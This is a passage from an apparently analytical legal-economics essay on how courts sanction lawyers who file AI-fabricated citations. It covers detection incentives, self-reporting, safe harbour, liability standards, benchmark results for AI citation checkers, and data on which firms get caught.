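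A fee award encourages lawyers to check their opponents' citations only if they must have checked to receive it. In *Whiting*, the judges describe noticing the fake citations themselves. They still ordered the sanctioned lawyers to reimburse the other side's full fees in all three appeals and pay double costs, according to eDiscovery Today's *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case* (2026). This compensated the opponents, but lawyers who expect to recover fees whether or not they check have no extra reason to do so.

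The California Court of Appeal did the opposite in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025). WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and that the reply brief contained many more fakes. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It also found the appeal frivolous, which often justifies making the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, but it refused to award any.

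The court refused because the winning lawyers "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and had apparently learned of them only from its show-cause order, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) calls this possibly the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations.

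Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) argues that *Noland* makes detection a form of "financial self-defense". That seems a fair description of the incentive, though the court said that fees would be appropriate in some cases and announced no general rule. Because the court refused to award fees, the lawyer who filed the fakes did not have to pay the other side's legal bill, leaving it to that side's innocent client. The court accepted a smaller penalty in this case to encourage better detection in later ones, which will work only if enough other lawyers hear about the decision and start checking.

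A different division of the same court went further in March 2026, in a dispute between former partners over a dog. The ABA Journal reports that the woman's lawyer had cited two fake cases in a letter. The man's lawyer answered the letter without noticing that the cases were fake, then cited them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that the man had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had failed to check them. Her lapse was more serious than missing the fake cases, because she had also passed them on to a judge.

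In *Nuvola*, the judge criticised the lawyer who hadn't checked the other lawyer's citations. She wrote that lawyers owe the court a basic check of each other's citations, and that the court should not be the "last line of defense against citations to fictional cases". She found his conduct troubling but not sanctionable, because he had cited nothing false himself.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be a "slippery slope". An economic argument also supports him. A brief's drafter can check it with the least effort, since a competent drafter has already read the cases. Making every opponent repeat the check creates extra work even when the brief is honest. Withholding a fee or criticising a lawyer in a written order is a milder way to get some of the same checking.

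### Can software do the looking?

The judge in *Nuvola* pointed out that Westlaw's Quick Check lets a lawyer upload a brief, including an opponent's, and get a list of its authorities. Such software could make detection depend much less on anyone's motives.

According to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025), the lawyer in *Noland* improved his brief with ChatGPT and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok, which failed to stop the fabrications. Mixon, who manages attorneys at the court that fined the lawyer, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI", but the best evidence suggests only that AI verifies citations badly when it doesn't look them up.

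That evidence comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The researchers first measured how often chatbots invent cases. They took court filings that contained AI fabrications, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default free version. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference. They didn't count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the results understate the problem.

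The early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of citations wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would make both figures too high. The test covers only one company's free models and ends in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

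Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI can catch such errors. Their benchmark has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have affected them. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and only 42 of them are correct. The texts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

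Most of the systems worked as agents that could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up references, search the web and read opinions, while keeping a written record of what they had confirmed. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors with these tools, up from 58.2% without them. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
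|---|---|---|
| Found: nonexistent cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Found: name and reference don't match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Found: altered quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Found: misstated content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Found: wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Found: all errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were correct (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines recall and precision and is high only when both are high. GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but also raised far more false alarms, and about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Newer models are now available and probably do better.

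The systems missed wrong page numbers most often, largely because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbering. More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps, and it sometimes wasted steps repeating a failed search when it should have concluded that the case was fake. Full briefs would strain such systems further, since the longest one the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations.

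Misstated content matters more than wrong page numbers. The Ninth Circuit warned in *LNU* that misstatements may be more dangerous than invented cases in the long run, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. A screen that reliably catches only invented cases lowers the sanction needed to make the $50 lookup worthwhile from $5,000 to about $280, but it gives people little reason to spend the rest of the two hours reading.

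### What false alarms cost

False alarms are a bigger problem in court than in the benchmark, because most real filings contain no fabrications. A common cause is an incomplete database. Roughly 10% of the real citations in the dataset use Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers that CourtListener can't resolve. Of the correct citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

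At those rates, an honest brief with 20 citations would get at least one false flag about 74% of the time from Gemini, 40% from GPT-5 and 20% from Claude Code. These figures assume independent errors and ignore false flags with other causes.

Suppose a court screens 1,000 such briefs and 20 of them contain fabricated cases. Claude Code would flag nearly all of the 20, along with about 190 honest briefs. If a clerk can clear each false alarm in ten minutes for $50, the false alarms cost about $500 per bad brief caught, which is well worth paying when each bad brief does $10,000 of harm. If every flag led to a show-cause order that cost the lawyer and the court $2,000, the false alarms would cost about $390,000, nearly twice the harm from all 20 bad briefs.

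Penalising people on the strength of a flag would also weaken deterrence. Let f be the chance that the court penalises an honest brief. A lawyer who skips the check expects to pay q · p · S + (1 − q) · f · S, while one who checks still expects to pay f · S. The difference between them is

q · (p − f) · S

With detection at 90%, raising f from zero to 20% increases the break-even sanction from $3,300 to about $4,300. Careful lawyers would then pay the fine one time in five, and some would no doubt stop citing obscure cases that the software can't find.

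So a flag should prompt someone to check, preferably before filing. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts could screen filings at or before submission. The closest existing example they give is a Stanford and Los Angeles County project that uses AI for a different task, checking default judgments for defects. They also want courts to give the public free access to all opinions. This would cut false alarms and help self-represented litigants, who can rarely afford Westlaw. Canada already has a free national database, and one Canadian tribunal said checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

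### The price of owning up

Finding some lapses would cost less if the people responsible reported them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard theory of enforcement. Its central idea is that someone who reports their own violation should face about the *expected* sanction, p · S, rather than the full sanction, S.

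With a $60,000 sanction and a 5% chance of detection, a lawyer who stays silent about a bad brief expects to lose $3,000. A self-interested lawyer will therefore report the brief if the penalty for doing so is slightly less than $3,000, but not if it is the full $60,000. Removing the penalty entirely would also lead the lawyer to report, but would weaken the incentive to check the brief in the first place. A penalty of about $3,000 preserves that incentive because a bad brief still costs the lawyer as much as before.

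Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from such a scheme. The authorities save the expense of detecting the people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

The sanctions that courts impose leave very little room to reward self-reporting. With a $3,000 sanction and 5% detection, the penalty for a self-reported lapse should be $150, and even a mild public rebuke probably hurts a lawyer more than a $150 fine. Raising the detection rate leaves more room. With 90% detection and a $3,300 sanction, the penalty for a self-reported lapse can be as high as about $3,000.

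The theory also fits careless lawyers imperfectly, because people can report only what they know about. A factory manager usually knows about a spill, but a lawyer who didn't check a brief doesn't know it contains a fake case. He tends to find out when the opponent complains or a judge asks, and by then detection is almost certain. A lawyer who reports an error that anyone else had only a 5% chance of finding should get 95% off the sanction, but one who confesses when detection is already 90% likely should get only 10% off.

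Treating a late confession more leniently than this would save the court a hearing and give the lawyer less reason to lie. But leniency after detection also makes it safer to stay silent. If the penalty for a lawyer who apologises after detection is $3,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, staying silent costs $150 on average. Reporting early would have to cost less than that to be the cheaper choice.

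### *Dec* and *LNU*

Two appeals from 2026 are often the natural comparison, although neither involved a clean self-report. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March, the Seventh Circuit found two nonexistent cases and an imaginary quotation in an immigration brief. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the lawyer could not explain them when the judges asked at oral argument, and she denied using AI. She apologised then and again in a later letter. In the letter, she called herself "way too technologically challenged" to use AI and said she supposed she had copied the passage from an old brief she could no longer find.

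The court only admonished her publicly. It believed her denial because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point, and it accepted that she had not made them knowingly. She had volunteered nothing before the judges raised the matter, so under Kaplow and Shavell's approach she had earned almost no reduction in her penalty. The leniency makes more sense as a response to a minor and apparently innocent error.

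The lawyer in *LNU* who noticed the two wrong cases came much closer to a real self-report. He told his colleague, who had signed the brief, and the colleague filed a motion to correct it, calling the fakes "typographical errors". The motion replaced *Eduardo v. Garland* with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder* with *Lai v. Holder*. The replacements were real cases with similar names, but they did not support the arguments. At oral argument, the first lawyer said several times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. It emerged that a law graduate without a licence had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

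The Ninth Circuit then found five more nonexistent citations in two of the firm's other briefs. It fined the two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months, as ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion had disclosed the AI use and apologised for the failure to check.

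Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm newsletter, quotes the court's statement that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". This is good advice for a lawyer whom three judges are already questioning, but it is less obviously true for one who has just found a fake that nobody else has noticed, because that lawyer can also say nothing. Reporting the fake would mean giving up a good chance of avoiding any penalty in return for a vague prospect that lesser sanctions "may" follow. A court that wants early reports would do better to publish the penalty for lapses that lawyers report themselves, as Oregon did with its fines.

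Other judges also punish defiance more heavily than the original lapse. In *Whiting*, where each lawyer paid a $15,000 fine, the court said that many litigants apologise but these lawyers had accused it of a "vast conspiracy", according to eDiscovery Today. The lawyer in *Nuvola* admitted everything and paid $1,000, although he also had to produce five talks or articles on the dangers of AI and the judge referred him for discipline. These cases differ in many other ways, so the gap between the payments doesn't measure how much candour reduces a penalty.

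Leniency may be spreading in the Seventh Circuit. An Indiana federal judge cited recent guidance from that court when he reduced a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000 (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*). But within two weeks, the Seventh Circuit itself fined a lawyer $5,000 over two briefs full of material ChatGPT had made up (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*).

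### Does the safe harbour make lapses free?

Rule 11's safe harbour rewards correction more generously than any of these judges did. A lawyer who withdraws a challenged paper within 21 days pays nothing on the opponent's motion, even though the opponent found the problem. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for self-reporting is zero when detection is nearly certain. Rodriguez would remove the safe harbour for fabricated authority.

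Suppose opponents find four of every five lapses that come to light and always serve a motion first, and the filer always withdraws in time. Only the lapses that judges find then lead to a sanction, so the effective probability of detection falls from 5% to 1%, and the break-even sanction rises from $60,000 to $300,000. The usual argument for a grace period is also weaker here, because a lawyer who may need three weeks to reconsider a doubtful legal theory can check in a few minutes whether a case exists.

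Defenders of the safe harbour can reply that it gets fake cases withdrawn quickly, before a judge relies on them. Without it, a lawyer who learns of a fake has more to gain from denying it, and an opponent can use the threat of sanctions to extract a settlement. Judges would also have to decide what counts as fabricated, and a citation slip can look exactly like an invention. Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation slips in appellate briefs written before chatbots, including a reference to volume 216 of a law report that should have been volume 276.

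The safe harbour also protects careless lawyers less than the calculation implies. An opponent can skip the motion and leave sanctions to the judge, as Avianca's lawyers did, though it may then lose its claim to fees under Rule 11. Removing the safe harbour would therefore mainly affect who gets paid, and so how hard opponents look for lapses.

The safe harbour's worse flaw may be that it lets a lawyer withdraw a brief without telling the judge why, so nobody knows to check that lawyer's other cases. In *Williams*, the appellant's lawyer tried to replace her brief after reading the other side's answer, saying only that the new version corrected the legal standard and citations. The Oregon Court of Appeals refused, writing that she should have disclosed at once that AI had fabricated law in the brief, and then asked permission to rewrite it.

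A compromise would keep the 21 days but require the filer to tell the court what went wrong and to pay for the opponent's wasted time. The payment would grow with delay, from almost nothing for a lawyer who caught the error on the day of filing to most of the other side's 23 hours for one who waited for the answering brief, as in *Williams*.

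## What should trigger a penalty: AI use, error, carelessness or bad faith

Courts have to decide what conduct to penalise as well as how large the penalty should be. They could penalise using AI at all, failing to disclose its use, filing a false statement, failing to check with reasonable care, or acting in bad faith. The choice affects what users do to avoid the penalty, and not every option would lead them to check the AI's output.

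| Trigger | How to avoid the penalty | Reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Work by hand, or hide the AI use | None |
| Failing to disclose AI use | Disclose it | None, unless disclosure makes others look harder |
| Filing a false statement (strict liability) | File nothing false | Yes, as far as checking finds errors |
| Failing to make a reasonable inquiry (negligence) | Check as much as the court requires | Yes, up to the required level |
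| Bad faith | Have no suspicion that anything is wrong | Little, and sometimes a reason not to look |

### Penalising AI use

If the penalty is for using AI, the judge doesn't have to determine how carefully the lawyer worked. Suppose a brief costs $2,400 to write by hand, $900 with AI and no checking, and $1,500 with AI and the usual $600 check. An expected penalty of $1,000 for using AI raises the cost of the checked brief to $2,500, so a careful lawyer goes back to writing by hand. The unchecked brief now costs $1,900, which is still the cheapest option. The penalty therefore deters careful use before careless use. An expected penalty above $1,500 would deter both, but it would also waste $900 on every brief that a lawyer would otherwise have written with AI and checked.

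Preserving people's skills is a better argument for such a penalty. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. Practice builds the person's skill, delegation lets it decay, and the person delegates more whenever the AI's work turns out better than their own. In the long run, people in the model either become fully skilled and work alone, or lose all their skill and delegate everything. Small differences in starting skill or reliance can determine which outcome a person reaches, and a more capable AI leads more people to delegate everything.

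Let h be the person's skill and a the AI's, each now on a scale from 0 to 1. Poor work costs the person (1 − h)² and poor AI work costs (1 − a)². Huang and Vishnoi then add a penalty that raises the loss on detected AI work to 1 − a. If p is the chance of detection, the average loss on AI work becomes

(1 − p) · (1 − a)² + p · (1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and p = 40%, this loss rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Someone with a skill of 0.45 loses about 0.30 by working alone, so the penalty leads them to delegate less and keep practising instead of delegating more and more.

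The result matters because people who can no longer do legal research will struggle to check it. But the model doesn't let people choose whether to check, so the penalty is the same for someone who corrects the AI's work and someone who never reads it. In one variant, people also learn from the AI's output. If this learning is as strong as the skill decay, those who delegate everything keep a skill level half the AI's. Reading the cases behind a draft plausibly teaches people in this way, so a penalty that gets them to check might preserve some skill without discouraging AI use. Huang and Vishnoi did not test any of this on people.

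### Penalising silence about AI use

Some courts require only disclosure of AI use. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*. The legal scholar Raymond Brescia, whose work Rodriguez discusses, thinks disclosure rules usefully complement sanctions, which come only after the damage is done.

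A notice of AI use could help opponents decide which briefs to check. Suppose it raises the chance of detecting a fake case from 5% to 50%. If 20% of unchecked briefs contain a fake case and the sanction is $3,000, a lawyer who doesn't check expects to lose $300 after disclosing and $30 after staying silent. If courts discover undisclosed AI use only when a fake case exposes it, the extra penalty for silence would have to exceed $27,000 to make disclosure cheaper. With a smaller penalty, careless lawyers would do better to stay silent, while lawyers who have checked everything could disclose at almost no risk, so the notices would direct opponents to the careful lawyers' briefs.

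Disclosure also becomes less informative as more people use AI. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Several Florida circuits had required disclosure and certification until the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) barred the state's courts from imposing these requirements, effective 15 June 2026. The court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of different duties.

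### Strict liability or negligence?

Florida replaced the local orders with the promise mentioned earlier, that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, which binds both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Under the same rule, the signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief. The promise about authorities has no such qualifier, so a false citation breaches it however careful the signer was. This is strict liability in form, but judges can soften it in practice because they "may", rather than must, impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal, after hearing the signer.

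Under a negligence rule, the signer is liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually call a check reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

Strict liability and negligence give the same incentive to check when a check finds every error. If it finds only half, the break-even sanction in the running example doubles to $120,000 under strict liability, because a lawyer who checks can still be sanctioned for the errors the check missed. Under negligence, a lawyer who checks doesn't risk a sanction, so the break-even sanction stays at $60,000. A negligence rule can therefore induce the same check with a smaller penalty.

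Strict liability is easier for a judge to apply, because the judge doesn't need to know what checking costs or how much was enough. It also makes users consider whether to use AI for the task at all. If a check finds half the errors, one brief in ten is still bad, which costs other people $1,000 on average. Using AI saves only $900 after the cost of the check, so society is better off if the brief is written by hand. A lawyer facing the $200,000 penalty under strict liability expects to pay that $1,000, and so writes by hand. Under negligence, a lawyer who checks owes nothing, and so still uses AI.

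The choice of trigger matters less for invented cases. Looking up the citations would expose nearly all of them, so a fake case in a brief is good evidence that nobody checked. The rules differ more over real cases that a lawyer has misread and over innocent slips. For example, a wrong volume number, a mistake lawyers made long before chatbots, would seem to breach the wording of Florida's rule.

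### How much checking is reasonable?

A negligence rule needs a standard of care. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, a lawyer may check less when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as quoted in *From Process to Evidence*. Rodriguez would require lawyers, at a minimum, to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point, and to review AI-written arguments for logic, clarity and merit. He quotes a Florida federal judge who requires lawyers to "carefully check every case citation, fact, and argument".

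*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* also opposes spot checks, arguing that a run of correct output lowers the reader's guard just before a fabrication. Its evidence is a model of a chatbot that produces six correct steps before an invented case, which is too simplified to show how real tools behave. Spot checks are still a poor way to find a rare fake, because checking three out of ten citations at random misses a single fake 70% of the time.

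A duty to check everything also has limits. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a draft doesn't show when the AI has left out an important case. Finding the omission means redoing the research, which cancels most of the benefit of delegating. Proportionate checking takes less work, but it requires lawyers to know how often their tool fails, and, as noted earlier, few can tell.

The disagreement mostly disappears when the duty is set separately for each step of checking. Looking up every case in a brief costs $50, and a bad brief does $10,000 of harm, so the lookup is worth doing if more than one brief in 200 contains a fake case. Even the best model Liu and colleagues tested would probably exceed that rate. Proportionate checking therefore requires looking up every case, as the stricter duty does. Reading all the cases costs another $550 and is worth it only if more than about one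 brief in 18 misstates a case, which depends on the tool and the task.

### The split over bad faith

The federal appeals courts disagree about the standard for Rule 11 sanctions when the judge starts the proceedings. According to Rodriguez, most, including the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits, ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, the same objective test they apply when an opponent requests sanctions. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh require conduct "akin to contempt", a phrase from the drafting committee's 1993 notes. Only the Second Circuit requires subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer knew or believed.

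The Second Circuit set its rule in *In Re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (Newman, 2003), a trademark case in which a law firm had let its client submit a false sworn statement. The trial judge started the sanctions proceedings only after the trial, when the firm could no longer withdraw the statement. According to FindLaw's *In re* (2003), the appeals court vacated the sanctions and held that bad faith is the right standard when the lawyer has lost that chance.

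Newman worried that under an objective test with no grace period, lawyers would hold back papers that a judge might later find unreasonable. He also relied on the committee's comparison with contempt. Judge Underhill, dissenting, read that comparison as a prediction of when judges would act, and noted that the drafters had dropped the bad-faith test in 1983 and not restored it in 1993.

The rule decided a 2024 case about fabricated citations, *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (Furman, 2024). A motion filed for Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, cited three nonexistent cases. Cohen had got them from Google's chatbot Bard and sent them to his own lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*). Schwartz thought they came from another lawyer on Cohen's team, whose reputation he trusted, and filed them. As Rodriguez recounts, Judge Furman believed this explanation. He found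 at most "extreme carelessness" and concluded he could not impose sanctions.

A Louisiana federal judge, whose circuit uses the objective test, sanctioned a lawyer for citing three fake cases. In Virginia, where the contempt comparison applies, a judge followed *Cohen* and imposed no sanction for two fake cases and two fake quotations. These cases also differed in other ways. The Second Circuit's rule does not give lawyers general immunity, since at least five other cases from that circuit on Rodriguez's list, including *Mata*, ended in sanctions.

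*Mata* and *Cohen* are still hard to reconcile. LoDuca in *Mata* and David Schwartz in *Cohen* each signed a filing with fake cases because he trusted another lawyer. Castel treated LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry as bad faith, while Furman, a judge of the same court, accepted that Schwartz honestly believed the cases were real. The lawyers in *Mata* stood by the fake cases after the court had questioned whether they existed, which may have made their earlier conduct look worse.

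A bad-faith test is a weak deterrent to carelessness. If judges find bad faith in one careless lapse out of five, the break-even sanction rises from $60,000 to $300,000. The test can also discourage half-hearted checks, because a lawyer who looks up a case, can't find it and files anyway has plainly had a warning, while one who looks up nothing can plead an honest mistake, unless the judge reasons as Castel did.

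Rodriguez proposes one objective test for all Rule 11 violations, whoever starts the proceedings. He answers the worry that this would make lawyers timid by saying that zealous advocacy doesn't require fake law. This is convincing for invented cases, because fear of citing them suppresses no legitimate argument. But his test would also cover genuine but bold arguments, which lawyers would have no chance to withdraw once a judge had challenged them, and there his answer is less convincing. An objective test limited to whether authorities exist and quotations are accurate would have allowed sanctions in *Cohen* and kept *Pennie*'s protection for arguments.

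### When penalties make people too careful

Lawyers who can't predict what a judge will call careless may check too much or too little. Richard Craswell and John Calfee argued in 1986 that an unclear standard gives people a reason to take more care than it requires, because extra care lowers the chance of being found careless. But the uncertainty also lets some careless people escape a penalty, which weakens the incentive to take care.

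Suppose a lawyer can file a brief unchecked, give it an ordinary check or add an extra review. The penalty is $200,000 and courts catch 5% of bad briefs, so a bad brief costs the lawyer $10,000 on average if judges always find carelessness. Under a clear standard, judges excuse anyone who made the ordinary check. Under a slightly unclear standard, they find carelessness in 100% of bad briefs that had no check, 50% of those that had an ordinary check and 10% of those that had an extra review. Under an erratic standard, they find it in 30%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

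| | No check | Ordinary check | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $0 | $600 | $750 |
| Briefs that are still bad | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Average harm to others | $2,000 | $400 | $300 |
| Checking cost plus harm | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| Lawyer's expected cost, clear standard | $2,000 | $600 | $750 |
| Lawyer's expected cost, slightly unclear standard | $2,000 | $800 | $780 |
| Lawyer's expected cost, erratic standard | $600 | $680 | $780 |

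The ordinary check is best for society. The lawyer chooses it under the clear standard, chooses the extra review under the slightly unclear one, and checks nothing under the erratic one. Strict liability avoids this problem because the lawyer bears both the cost of checking and the harm, and so chooses the ordinary check.

The fines that American lawyers typically pay, $3,000, are far too small to make them excessively careful on their own, but fear of suspension or bad publicity might.

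Excessive caution can also leave people without legal help. *From Process to Evidence* cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and reports that legal aid organisations are adopting AI quickly. Suppose a client can pay at most $2,000 for a brief, and a lawyer can write it for $1,500 by using AI and checking its work, or for $2,400 by hand. If heavy penalties scare the lawyer away from AI, the client may ask a chatbot directly, with nobody to check the answer. This is a good reason to penalise missing checks instead of AI use and to tell lawyers exactly which checks will protect them, but a weaker reason to excuse a lawyer who skipped a $50 lookup.

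### Rewarding visible checking

Courts and employers could also look at the checking itself, without waiting for an error. Huang and colleagues add a reward for observable checking to their model, equal to γ for each unit of effort. In the notation of the earlier section on rational users, the first moment of checking is then worthwhile if

(1 − a) · [(b + L) · h − W] · φ′(0) + γ > V′(0)

The worker from that section who faced a loss of 6 delegated without checking, because the first unit of effort costs 1 and brings a benefit of only 0.84. A reward of 0.2, the size Huang and colleagues use in their illustration, is just enough to make this worker start checking. But the worker stops at about 8% of full effort and catches only about 2% of the AI's errors. Full effort requires a reward of about 0.5, half the cost of the check. The employer has to pay it on every delegated task, including those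 where the AI made no mistake.

The reward also works only if someone can see the effort. A research database could log which cases a lawyer opened and when. The log would prove that a case exists and that somebody opened it, but not that anybody read it carefully. Courts have no budget for bonuses, but they could reward lawyers by accepting a complete log as proof of a proper lookup. That would also remove much of the uncertainty that leads to excessive care. Lawyers might object to revealing their research, and *From Process to Evidence* notes that at least one New York court has conditionally protected a litigant's AI prompts. But a log of only the cases cited in the filed brief would reveal much less than prompts do.

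A written policy is weaker evidence than a log. *From Process to Evidence* describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output.

### Do certificates add anything?

New York's court system adopted a model rule in March 2026 that individual judges may apply. It requires users of AI to "carefully review" their filings and independently ensure that they contain no fabricated material, and their signature certifies the review. This certification may add little, because a signature under Rule 11 already certifies a reasonable inquiry, and someone who signs a brief without checking it will probably sign a certificate without checking it too. *From Process to Evidence* adds that a certificate shows only that a review took place, which is weak evidence that the review found the errors.

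A more specific certificate would answer much of this objection. If a lawyer has to state "I have opened every case cited here", a false statement is a knowing lie rather than carelessness. David Schwartz could not have defended signing that by saying he trusted a colleague, so the statement would have closed the gap in *Cohen* without changing the bad-faith standard. It would also give signers a clear instruction when they need it. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people checked more when warned that the system made errors, but not when reminded of their responsibility. New York's promise of careful review is closer to the reminder, although its mention of fabricated cases helps. The objection still holds for reading and interpretation, because no short statement can show that a lawyer understood a case.

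Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of safety regulation with liability suggests a similar division. Rules set in advance work better when people who cause harm often aren't sued or can't pay for the damage. Liability works better when people know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and it saves money because courts act only after something goes wrong. A rule seems better suited to checking that cited cases exist, because fabricated citations often escape detection and every lawyer can use the same simple lookup. If 20 briefs in 1,000 contain a fake case, requiring the lookup for all of them costs $50,000 and could prevent $200,000 of harm. Liability seems better suited to reading the cases, because requiring lawyers to read every case in all 1,000 briefs would cost another $550,000, and the lawyer usually knows better than a rule-maker which cases the argument depends on.

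## Penalties for people who cannot pay

Some of the penalties calculated so far are larger than many lawyers' savings. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed the behaviour of "judgment-proof" people, who could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 like liability of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose, and so they take too little care.

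### How wealth limits a fine

Let w be the most that a court can take from a person. A sanction of S then counts only up to w, so the checking condition becomes

q · p · min(S, w) > c

Suppose the lawyer in the running example has only $20,000. With an error rate of 20% and a detection rate of 5%, skipping the check costs at most $200 on average, while the check costs $600. The break-even sanction is $60,000, but any fine above $20,000 deters this lawyer no more than a fine of $20,000 would.

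Courts could still get the lawyer to check the brief by catching more than 15% of bad briefs instead of 5%. They could also impose a penalty other than a fine, such as taking away the right to practise, or hold someone with more money liable. The lawyer would also have reason to check if checking cost less than $200.

Invented cases are easier to deter. Looking up every case costs $50, so a fine slightly above $5,000 is enough to make the lookup worthwhile, and this lawyer can pay that much. But no fine will get the same lawyer to do the full two-hour check.

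Limited wealth is also not the main reason today's fines deter so little, because a lawyer with $20,000 can pay the typical $3,000 fine. Wealth would matter for most lawyers only if courts raised fines towards the levels the theory requires. Even then, w can be much larger than a lawyer's savings, because a court can let someone with a good income pay in instalments.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes being unable to pay from not getting caught, two problems that earlier writers often treated as one. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a lack of money. Each problem also makes the other worse. If courts catch only 5% of bad briefs, the penalty must be $200,000 to reflect the harm, which is ten times what this lawyer has, but if they catch half, it falls to $20,000, the most the lawyer can pay.

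Shavell found that limited wealth does less to weaken care under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful person owes nothing under negligence. In the earlier example of a check that finds only half the errors, the break-even sanction was $60,000 under negligence and $120,000 under strict liability. A lawyer with $80,000 would therefore check under negligence but not under strict liability.

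This result depends on care requiring effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money. Someone who expects a sanction to take everything they own loses little by spending some of it on precautions first. Shavell's version seems to fit a lawyer who checks a brief personally, and MacMinn's fits one who pays someone else to check it.

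### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn has the best data on which lawyers end up in the record. From Charlotin's database, she took the 114 American cases with court orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025 in which the court or the opponent attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. She then looked up the size of each firm involved. The total is 129 firms because some cases involved more than one.

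| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. Half of those involved a version of ChatGPT, six involved a Westlaw product and five involved Claude. More people use ChatGPT than its rivals, so these counts don't show that it produces more fake cases than they do. The mix of tools may also be different in the other 80 cases.

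Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess a firm's size, for instance by treating a lawyer without a website as a solo practitioner. But the overall pattern would change only if she had guessed wrong very often.

### Do small firms err more, or get caught more?

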